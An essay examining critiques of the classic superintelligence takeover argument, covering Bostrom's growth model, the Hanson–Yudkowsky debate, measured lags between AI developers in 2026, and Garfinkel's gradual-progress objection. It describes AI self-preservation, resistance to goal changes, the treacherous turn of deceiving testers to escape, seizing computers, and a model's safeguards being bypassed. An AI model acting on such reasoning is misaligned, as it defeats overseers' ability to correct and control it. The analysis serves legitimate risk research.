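# The critique that superintelligence theory neglects deployment, competition and institutions

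## The classic argument and what it assumed

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Between the 1960s and 2014, a few writers developed what is now known as the classic argument, that creating superintelligence could end human control of the future, and perhaps human life. The British mathematician I. J. Good contributed the idea of machines designing better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, developed it in essays and online debates during the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). There was very little other writing on existential accidents with AI, according to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel, then a researcher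 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is one of several critics of the classic argument.

In the classic argument, a single agent (a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals) improves itself quickly and overpowers everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson, the engineer Eric Drexler, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Garfinkel have objected, from different perspectives, that this leaves out much of what happens when a technology arrives. Firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, rival developers copy one another, many systems run at once, customers stop using products that misbehave, and governments legislate. Some of these processes might make a catastrophe less likely, but others, especially competition, might make one more likely or cause a kind that the classic argument does not describe.

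### From Good to Bostrom

Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine in his 1965 paper as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

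Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He mentions the danger only briefly, in a passage that Bostrom quotes in full, where he writes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The passage covers only the first machine and does not consider a second one built by somebody else.

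Yudkowsky argued that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people picture as the two ends of the intelligence scale, stand at almost the same point on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and every other sort of possible mind. An AI could therefore improve for years while still looking dumb, then cross the entire human range in a month or so. Yudkowsky also separated power from goals. In a comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their 2008 blog exchange, he argued that a mind stronger than every other could still leave people alone if it had the right kind of final values, so the outcome depends on whether it would have them.

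### The argument step by step

Bostrom's answer begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so an intelligent system need not be wise or benevolent. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular beach, calculate digits of pi or make paperclips.

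Taken alone, this is a claim about what is possible. To argue about what is likely, Bostrom adds that simple goals are easier to program than human flourishing or justice, and that a programmer in a hurry to get the system working would pick an easy one. Garfinkel attacks this kind of inference. In an example from Lempel and colleagues, most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but this doesn't help predict what aeroplanes will be like, because the process that produces them selects against open windows. Developers also no longer write out every behaviour by hand. Machine learning already produces systems that recognise faces, a task nobody can specify precisely. The number of possible goals does not settle whether the same methods will produce alignment, meaning an AI system that pursues what its developers or users intend.

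The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. An agent that wants to make paperclips has a reason to keep existing, because it can't make them if it doesn't exist. It also has a reason to stop people from rewriting its goals, since a future self with other goals would make fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help it achieve nearly any goal. On this reasoning, the agent might see humans as a threat to its plan, and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

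Both sides tend to overlook Bostrom's qualification that the case for unlimited resource-gathering is strongest for an agent without serious rivals. Agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and Bostrom concedes that the presence of other powerful agents complicates matters in ways "we do not currently fully understand". So the premise about resource-gathering, which is usually treated as a claim about a single AI's psychology, also depends on how many AI systems there are.

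One agent might have no serious rivals because recursive self-improvement could give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Its holder could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker. Bostrom compares this position to that of the United States between 1945 and 1949, which alone had nuclear weapons and did not use them to take over the world. Conquest would have been enormously costly. Human states also rarely gamble everything for more territory, and human conspirators have to worry that a smaller group among them will turn on the rest. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might have no such worries, but it would be free of the worry about betrayal from within only if it were "a single unified agent".

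The remaining step explains why nobody would notice the danger in time. If developers test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well, an AI with hostile goals and enough understanding of its situation would behave well in order to get out. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn: the AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. This can happen even without deliberate deceit. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might give helpful answers for years, until it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Critics reply mostly by pointing to what developers would learn from earlier, weaker systems.

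Bostrom never sets out the steps as a formal proof, so readers have had to reconstruct them. One online review, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, lists decisive strategic advantage as the second premise, after the premise that somebody will build a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives a more recent reconstruction in five steps: people cannot specify exactly what they want; the AI adopts self-preservation and similar instrumental goals; it improves itself past human level; it resists correction; and it is by then too capable for anyone to regain control. None of these steps involves rival developers or a second AI that might get in the way of the first.

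### Bostrom's growth relation

Most of this depends on speed. Bostrom sorts takeoffs (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom admits that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened, and still thinks a slow one improbable. The reasoning rests on a simple relation:

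rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Bostrom adds up three sources of it: the system's work on itself, the work of the project that runs it, and contributions from the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. It can rise and fall as the system improves. A jigsaw puzzle is similar: the edges are easy, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places are left.

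A worked case shows how much the second term matters. Write I for the system's intelligence. Let the project and the outside world together supply one unit of effort, let the system supply I units, and hold recalcitrance at 10. Then

dI/dt = (1 + I)/10

The quantity 1 + I grows at a rate of a tenth of its own size per period, so it grows exponentially and doubles every 10 × ln 2 periods, or about 6.9. At I = 1, the system's own effort equals everyone else's, which Bostrom calls the crossover. From there, I reaches 3 after 1 + I doubles once and exceeds 2,000 after it doubles ten times.

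If every gain makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance is 10 × I, the equation becomes dI/dt = (1 + I)/(10 × I). As I grows, the right-hand side approaches one tenth, and growth becomes roughly linear.

| Periods elapsed | I, if recalcitrance stays at 10 | I, if recalcitrance is 10 × I |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 34.7 | 63 | 5.7 |
| 69.3 | 2,047 | 9.6 |

The system improves itself in both columns. Only one of them looks like an explosion.

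Recalcitrance might also fall as the system improves. If it is 10/I, then from the same starting point I goes to infinity at 6.9 periods, when it would have reached only 3 with constant recalcitrance. One of Bostrom's illustrations has this form. A system's capacity at first doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom notes that physical limits would eventually stop this growth.

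So a forecast of an explosion is largely a forecast about recalcitrance, and Bostrom grants that nobody yet knows the shape of that curve. He does give reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low around the human level. A project could buy more computers. A machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but vastly faster, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. One missing insight might arrive after everything else was ready. Participants in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, objected to the first two reasons that developers would already have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. That objection seems right, and language models have since supported it, at least for reading. Developers trained them on much of the Internet long before the models could match skilled people at most work.

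A fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance, because optimization power could rise quickly enough on its own. Success attracts money and staff, and after the crossover the system itself contributes most of the effort to improve it. But the same reading group pointed out that many projects attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom concludes only that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, which he still considers possible.

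Several things stay fixed while I grows in this model:

- **The number of AI systems.** There is one I. If twenty developers have systems of similar ability, the equation describes any one of them and is silent about the other nineteen.
- **The behaviour of rivals.** The rest of the world appears only as a source of help to the system in question. Bostrom mentions in passing that some outside effort might go into competing projects, but the equation has no place for what those projects then build, copy or sabotage.
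- **How AI comes into use.** Intelligence turns straight into further improvement. Nobody has to sell the system, find customers for it, or fit it into a hospital or a factory.
- **How governments respond.** A law could in principle raise recalcitrance, and for one kind of machine intelligence, computer emulations of human brains, Bostrom does say that political campaigns might have that effect. The same paragraph adds that competition might just as well push restrictions aside. Neither possibility enters the calculations.

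Any model this simple leaves things out, which is a serious problem only when a conclusion depends on them. Whether one AI could dominate the world depends on rivals and governments, which this model omits, so any discussion of them elsewhere in the classic texts matters.

### What the texts say about rivals and institutions

Bostrom does discuss competition and institutions, so the unqualified charge of neglect is false. His chapter on decisive strategic advantage opens with how followers imitate leaders, and he adds that a leader may also face expropriation, taxation or a break-up under anti-monopoly law. A table of Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, shows gaps of one month to five years between the leader and the nearest follower. Such gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, which is why takeoff speed matters so much to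 the argument.

In the moderate case, Bostrom thinks it could go either way. In his example, one project enters takeoff six months ahead of another, and each needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and could use those months to shut the rival down. The example assumes that the second project learns nothing from the first. A few pages earlier, Bostrom had argued that a leader becomes harder to imitate when it is far ahead, and that an AI has no disgruntled employees to leak its secrets.

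Bostrom also discusses governments, mostly as security services. He expects states to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to takeoff, and thinks they might steal or destroy foreign ones. They might also miss the signs, because the subject has become an embarrassment to respectable scientists or because industry lobbies against alarm. He covers ordinary politics under slow takeoff, where he lists treaties, new experts, grassroots campaigns and trial and error. Even a moderate takeoff could bring mass protests by laid-off workers. These pages are reasonable, but Bostrom then argues that a slow takeoff is improbable and leaves most of what they describe out of his main argument.

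The book leaves institutions out mainly because it expects AI to advance quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a newer paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also claims that the world would have to handle a series of challenges far faster than human institutions are designed to. If that is right, leaving out slow institutions does little harm, but it is a large omission if AI arrives over decades.

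The book also describes gradual deployment, in a story that leads up to the treacherous turn. AI spreads into trains, cars, household robots and weapons. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone kills civilians, and a public debate follows in which some people call for regulation. The systems then improve, accidents become rarer, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Developers apply that lesson to a far more general system, where it fails. Parts of the story now resemble the news, but the years of experience in it produce only false confidence. Investigators never find the deeper fault, and regulation consists only of rituals that slow nothing down.

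Bostrom devotes a chapter to multipolar outcomes, in which there are several powerful actors or AI systems and none is dominant. Much of it builds on economic work by Hanson, who is also one of the classic argument's main critics. It assumes light regulation, secure property rights and a fairly quick arrival of cheap digital workers. Under these assumptions, wages fall below what a person needs to live on. Bostrom draws a comparison with the American horse population, which fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, but notes that people, unlike horses, own capital and can organise politically. He then asks whether a singleton would form later anyway, through a second technological leap, through organisations made up of perfectly loyal digital workers, or by treaty.

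The chapter covers only society *after* the transition, when superintelligent competitors already exist. It leaves out the long period before that, when AI does some jobs well and others badly, and firms, courts and regulators are still working out what to do with it.

Competition before the transition comes up near the end of the book, in a discussion of races between projects. Each project fears that another will overtake it, so each spends less on safety. In a simple formal model, the danger grows with the number of competitors. The suggested remedies are collaboration and giving competitors a stake in one another's success. In this argument, rivals make the first superintelligence more dangerous by hurrying its development. The race model leaves out the possibility that rivals' own systems could contain it, or that customers might reward the safer product.

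There is less evidence about Yudkowsky, but it is more explicit. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, including leaks of information, shared standards and anti-trust law. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He said that most of his attention went to cumulative advantage and to how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He listed trust-busting and binding agreements to share the proceeds among the things that others often focus on. He therefore knew about these forces and judged that recursive improvement mattered more.

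Only a narrower version of the critique therefore holds up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both discuss rivals, and Bostrom discusses politics at some length. But in the passages that argue from a capable machine to catastrophe, rivals and politics either come into play too late or push in only one direction, and the growth relation has no term through which they could slow the leader.

Critics have focused on different processes that the classic argument left out. Hanson focuses mainly on spillover, the spread of one developer's advances to others through publication, staff moves, copying or trade. Garfinkel stresses gradual progress and the small failures that would come before large ones, and Drexler argues that AI may take the form of many specialised services with no single agent behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor write about institutions and about diffusion, the process by which people and organisations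 adopt a technology and reorganise around it. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them, complicates their case because a developer does not have to wait for customers. Competition and the interaction of many systems often worry the critics more than they reassure them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has written about structural risk, harm that arises from the incentives and relations among actors, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has described how people could gradually lose influence over the future without a sudden seizure of power.

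## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

Hanson's objection about spillover dates from his 2008 blog exchange with Yudkowsky about whether a single AI could improve so fast that it left everyone else behind. They debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Yudkowsky later set out his side in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and Hanson restated his own in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book.

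Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagreed about who would share in it. In a global takeoff, many firms and countries speed up together because they trade with and copy one another. In a local takeoff, one project speeds up alone. Yudkowsky thought a local takeoff likely and expected it to take weeks or hours. In their debate at Jane Street, this scenario was often described as "a brain in a box in a basement".

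### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson's opening post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, describes an imaginary company called UberTool. Engineers use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. UberTool believes it has found an unusually good circle and plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists and say what would convince them the plan had even a tiny chance.

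The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, earlier than almost anyone, and had a skilled team working on the right set of tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it. Most tools, he wrote, also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

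According to Hanson, a lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson calls lumpy design, and small when competitors need one another's products, because a supplier then gains from its customer's success. Leads also shrink when information leaks. Early life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival form, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over their neighbours, mainly, Hanson thinks, because information had become easier to copy.

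Hanson also draws his evidence about speed from farming and industry. He roughly estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 900 years under farming, and has doubled every 15 years since industry arrived. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by more than 200, and the shift to industry multiplied it by 60. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time to between a few weeks and three months, and Hanson has since used a figure of two months. That would be a very fast takeoff, but in his version it happens across the whole economy rather than within one project.

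In 2014 Hanson objected to Bostrom by asking what would let one small project innovate faster than everyone else combined. On his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind does by combining a great many specialised modules. To out-innovate the world across the board, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules. Better software helps everyone write more software, so the project gains no advantage if that feedback works about as well outside it as inside. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's work, but it would also deprive the project of the revenue it needs to grow.

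Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. He allowed an exception for computer emulations of human brains. An emulation is of little use until it works almost perfectly, so an emulation project might go from worthless to very valuable in one step.

### Yudkowsky's case for a runaway leader

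Yudkowsky looked for precedents further back than farming. He asked Hanson how Engelbart's case differed from the two times something had taken over the world, with the first self-copying life and with the human brain. Natural selection can't plan ahead, yet it produced humans from an ape ancestor in a few million years. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought most of the difference lay in how they work.

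*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* turns this into a claim about returns on cognitive reinvestment, Yudkowsky's term for how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each step from ape to human had been far harder than the one before, evolution would have needed vastly more selection to take the later steps, and apparently it did not. So difficulty may not rise steeply near the human level, and an AI that reached that level could keep improving. In Bostrom's terms, this is an argument that recalcitrance stays low.

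Yudkowsky's second argument is about recursion. Engelbart's mouse made engineers somewhat faster but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the designer. He told Hanson that this difference, along with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AI systems would accumulate advantages any faster than a human team with good tools.

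They also disagreed about how many discoveries were still missing. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing programs from superhuman ones, though perhaps only one or two, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions. "Foom" is their nickname for a fast, local takeoff. Hanson thought that the sizes of insights roughly follow a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones. He also argued that what people know collectively matters more than how well any one brain works. The rest of humanity, he said, would outcompete a group of slightly better-designed humans isolated in a forest. Yudkowsky answered that other animals have had millions of years longer than humans to accumulate whatever they could, but could not compete without the right kind of brain.

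Some of Yudkowsky's defenders have since used Hanson's emphasis on spreading ideas to argue against him. If growth depends on how quickly an innovation gets from the person who had it to the person who can use it, a single very large AI has an advantage, because its parts can share an idea in a fraction of a second. This is a reasonable point about speed, but it doesn't show whether the ideas would stay inside the AI.

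For the same reason, the human brain is a weaker precedent than it looks. Rival AI developers can read one another's notes, hire one another's staff and buy one another's tools, whereas chimpanzees could do none of this with humans. In this respect, the developers are more like neighbouring farmers than neighbouring species. Yudkowsky's precedent would apply if the leader became so advanced that its rivals could no longer understand or use what it produced.

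### How copying limits a lead

Advances spread between AI developers through publication, staff moves and trade, and more recently through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A simple calculation shows how much these channels matter.

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months, and a rival working alone would double its own every six. After three years the leader has doubled nine times and the rival six, so the leader is ahead by a factor of eight. After five years the factor is 32, and under these assumptions it keeps growing without limit.

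Now let the rival copy as well. Measure the gap between them in doublings, and suppose that copying closes a fifth of it each month. The leader's faster research adds 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 of a doubling to the gap each month. The gap stops growing when copying removes as much as research adds:

gap = (1/12) ÷ (1/5) = 5/12 of a doubling

This is a lead of about 1.3 times, and it stays there however long the race goes on. The rival has more to copy when it is further behind, so it can keep the lead from growing even if it never becomes as inventive as the leader. If copying closes only a twentieth of the gap each month, the lead settles at about 3.2 times.

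The calculation also shows when spillover fails. The leader might find ways to prevent copying. It might speed up while copying stays slow. If its capability doubles every month and nothing else in the first example changes, its lead settles at a factor of about 18 instead of 1.3. Or its advantage might be something rivals cannot copy at all. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2008. He pointed out that many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers across the Internet could then keep other AIs off them.

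Even in peacetime, access to a design does not guarantee the means to use it. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work. But running it for customers takes dozens of specialised chips. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, as saying that such a model is open but most of those who have it cannot run it.

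### What a lag of three months is worth

People usually report the distance between AI developers as a lag, the time that the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Turning a lag into a ratio requires one more number, the doubling time of capability:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a leader three months ahead is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as its follower. The ratio rises to 2.8 with Hanson's two-month doubling time, 8 with monthly doubling, and more than 8,000 with weekly doubling. So the lag could stay at three months throughout a takeoff while the leader went from slightly better to overwhelmingly better. In July 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, made the same observation about Chinese models, which trailed by fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

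Hanson's position therefore depends on copying speeding up along with everything else. If research and copying both become ten times faster, the lag shrinks to a tenth of its length and the ratio stays the same. Some copying probably would speed up, since a rival could use its own AI systems to reproduce the leader's results. Other channels would not, because staff still have to give notice and chip factories take years to build.

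These ratios are hard to interpret because capability has no natural unit. Mozilla measured it by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By that measure, open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose ability was doubling every 5.5 months, so the formula gives a ratio of about 1.7. A model that can handle a seven-hour task instead of a four-hour one is more capable, but that difference would hardly let it dominate the world. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, or whether any ratio of this kind could show that a project had one.

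### How the predictions have turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checked the debate for claims that events had since tested. Its reviewer found Hanson's record a little better overall, but thought different weightings could support anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, according to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
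| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated content | Hanson |
| Can AI skip most of what humans have learned? | Largely | No | Unclear |

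In 2008 AI researchers used many incompatible designs, so Yudkowsky expected that an AI's improvements to itself would not spread to other projects. Hanson said that new technologies usually begin in many confusing forms and then settle on a common one. AI has since followed that pattern. Most leading systems now use one type of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with language, speech and images.

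Several readers disputed the verdict on sharing what systems have learned. One pointed out that two language models can train on each other's outputs but can't directly exchange their internals. Another said that developers mostly retrain from scratch and throw the old model away. These objections seem fair for the internals, but training on outputs is distillation, and a rival that can do it doesn't need access to the internals.

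Yudkowsky's guess about computing power looks worse. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used for large training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on it. Yudkowsky has since said that this reflects the limits of human researchers, not a basic fact about computer science. That is hard to test at present, but if he is right, AI systems that do research better than people might discover methods that need much less computing power, and the lead might then go to whoever had those systems first.

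New evidence on the question about human knowledge has appeared since the review. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players of the board game Go within days, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to manage without human content. Language models then seemed to favour Hanson, since they learned from much of what people have written. But developers now devote a far smaller share of their effort to training on such text. Post-training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from specialised examples, took about 5% of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, used in early 2024. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives a projection of 55% for late 2026. This shift only partly supports Yudkowsky,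 because some of the specialised examples still come from human experts.

Neither man has changed his main conclusion. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information, or have it in the wrong format. He still held that innovation consists mostly of small steps, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he put human-level AI at least a century away. That forecast now looks very doubtful. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models in September 2026 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. Hanson's argument about sharing does not depend on his forecast and has held up much better.

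Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that AI had become broadly capable faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took this to mean that reality could be even more extreme than he had argued. He still thought that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would very probably improve itself into a superintelligence. The evidence from 2008 to 2026 does not cover that stage. Hanson can point out that leads have stayed small so far, but Yudkowsky can reply that he would expect this until shortly before the end.

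### Measured leads in late 2026

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can download and test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each one's score on a combined index of tests and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

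A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Among other well-known open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The lag has therefore gone up and down for two years without closing or steadily widening.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends heavily on the test. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag on general capability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced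 models, found a lag of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Public test scores probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of tests and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen. Thezvi similarly judged that Kimi K3 did better on tests than it would in practice, and put it about six months behind.

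A case from cybersecurity illustrates this lag. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the few months that Anthropic's advantage lasted fit the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured.

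These figures also exaggerate how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* observed in November 2026 that most of the leading American developers sit between Anthropic and Moonshot. To form a singleton, a project would have to outrun these developers too, and they are closer to the leader than the best open-weight model is.

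### The United States and China

The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They put the capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

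Two buildings aren't enough to compare two countries, but chip production shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. American export controls limit Chinese firms' access to both chips and the equipment for making them.

Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, probably in large part because of distillation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concluded that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this to about 6.5. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports these figures second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the direct measurements. Several leading Chinese developers deny that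 distillation explains their progress.

Staff moves mostly bring talent and knowledge to the United States, which already leads. Well-known researchers have left for Chinese companies, but Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments, a shortage that China's large electricity supply doesn't make up for.

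This makes the Chinese lag sensitive to policy. In September 2026, Mozilla's figures showed open-weight models, most of the best of them Chinese, improving faster than closed ones. Had both trends continued, open-weight models would have caught up in about eleven months. By November, Tom's Hardware reported that the United States had restricted Chinese firms' use of rented chips elsewhere in Asia, that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and that the lag might grow to nine months. At a four-month doubling time, a lag of nine months instead of four would raise the ratio from 2 to 4.8. This significant increase would result from deliberate attempts to stop copying, which were largely absent from Hanson's examples of farming and industry.

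### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these lags measure the time between public releases. A developer finishes training a model some time before releasing it, and may never release it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a leader held its best model back for three months, a public lag of three months would mean a real lag of six. With capability doubling every four months, the leader's model would be about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's, rather than 1.7 times.

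Followers have unreleased models too, so the correction isn't always this large. Between two closed developers, it could widen or narrow the gap, because the one that looks second might be slower to release its models. But an open-weight developer that wants users and reputation has a reason to release its best work quickly, while a leader worried about misuse has a reason to wait, so the public figure probably understates the lead between them.

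Holding a model back also weakens spillover, because rivals cannot distil from answers they never see and they learn less about which methods work. The lags of recent years arose while the leaders were selling access to nearly everything they built, which helped their rivals keep up. A leader that kept its best systems for its own research would give up revenue, as Hanson said in 2014 of secretive projects, but investors might cover the loss for a while, and the research might go faster.

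## Gradual progress and the chance to learn from small failures

A secret lead of a few months matters most if the hidden system is unlike anything people have handled before. If it is only somewhat better than last year's models, its developers will at least know how such models tend to go wrong. Garfinkel's main objection to the classic argument depends on this difference. He accepts that AI may one day far outperform people, but doubts that it will get there in one leap from systems that hardly mattered.

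Garfinkel made the case most fully in his interview with Lempel and colleagues, published in July 2020. In *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, he wrote that it was recorded about a year earlier. The recording therefore predates nearly all the language models now relevant to the question.

### A brain in a box, or a smooth expansion

Garfinkel uses Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box" for a scenario in which AI systems spend years doing narrow jobs, such as recognising images, without changing the world much. Then, within a month or even a day, somebody has a single system about as good as a person at almost every mental task. This leap comes before the one from human level to superintelligence, which Bostrom discusses at length. Garfinkel could not recall any argument for the earlier leap in Bostrom's book. That is slightly unfair, because Bostrom does give an example that would produce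 it, in which one missing insight arrives after everything else is ready, but the example is brief.

Garfinkel called his alternative "smooth expansion". In this scenario, AI systems can do a few more human tasks each year. Individual systems also become more general, work over longer periods and need less supervision. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it has long been better than people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems already exist. Garfinkel did not insist on this version. He took seriously Drexler's view that very general systems may never matter much, and thought the most likely future was a gradual one too messy to describe.

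Lempel asked whether AI that was good at programming might leap from there to being good at everything else. Garfinkel replied that research consists of many tasks. Making a better chip, for example, involves designing the chip, planning the factory and finding materials. If AI takes over these jobs a few at a time, there is no particular year in which science goes from human to automated.

Smooth expansion would help people in four ways. They could extrapolate from trends, since computers don't become 10,000 times faster overnight, whereas a mathematical breakthrough might come on any day. They would see small failures before large ones, because moderately important AI systems would misbehave before any system could do worldwide damage. They could test safety methods on crude systems and correct them as the systems improved. And they could use earlier AI to examine later AI. Garfinkel did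 not think these advantages guaranteed a good outcome. People have known about climate change for decades without dealing with it adequately, though he thought they were much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

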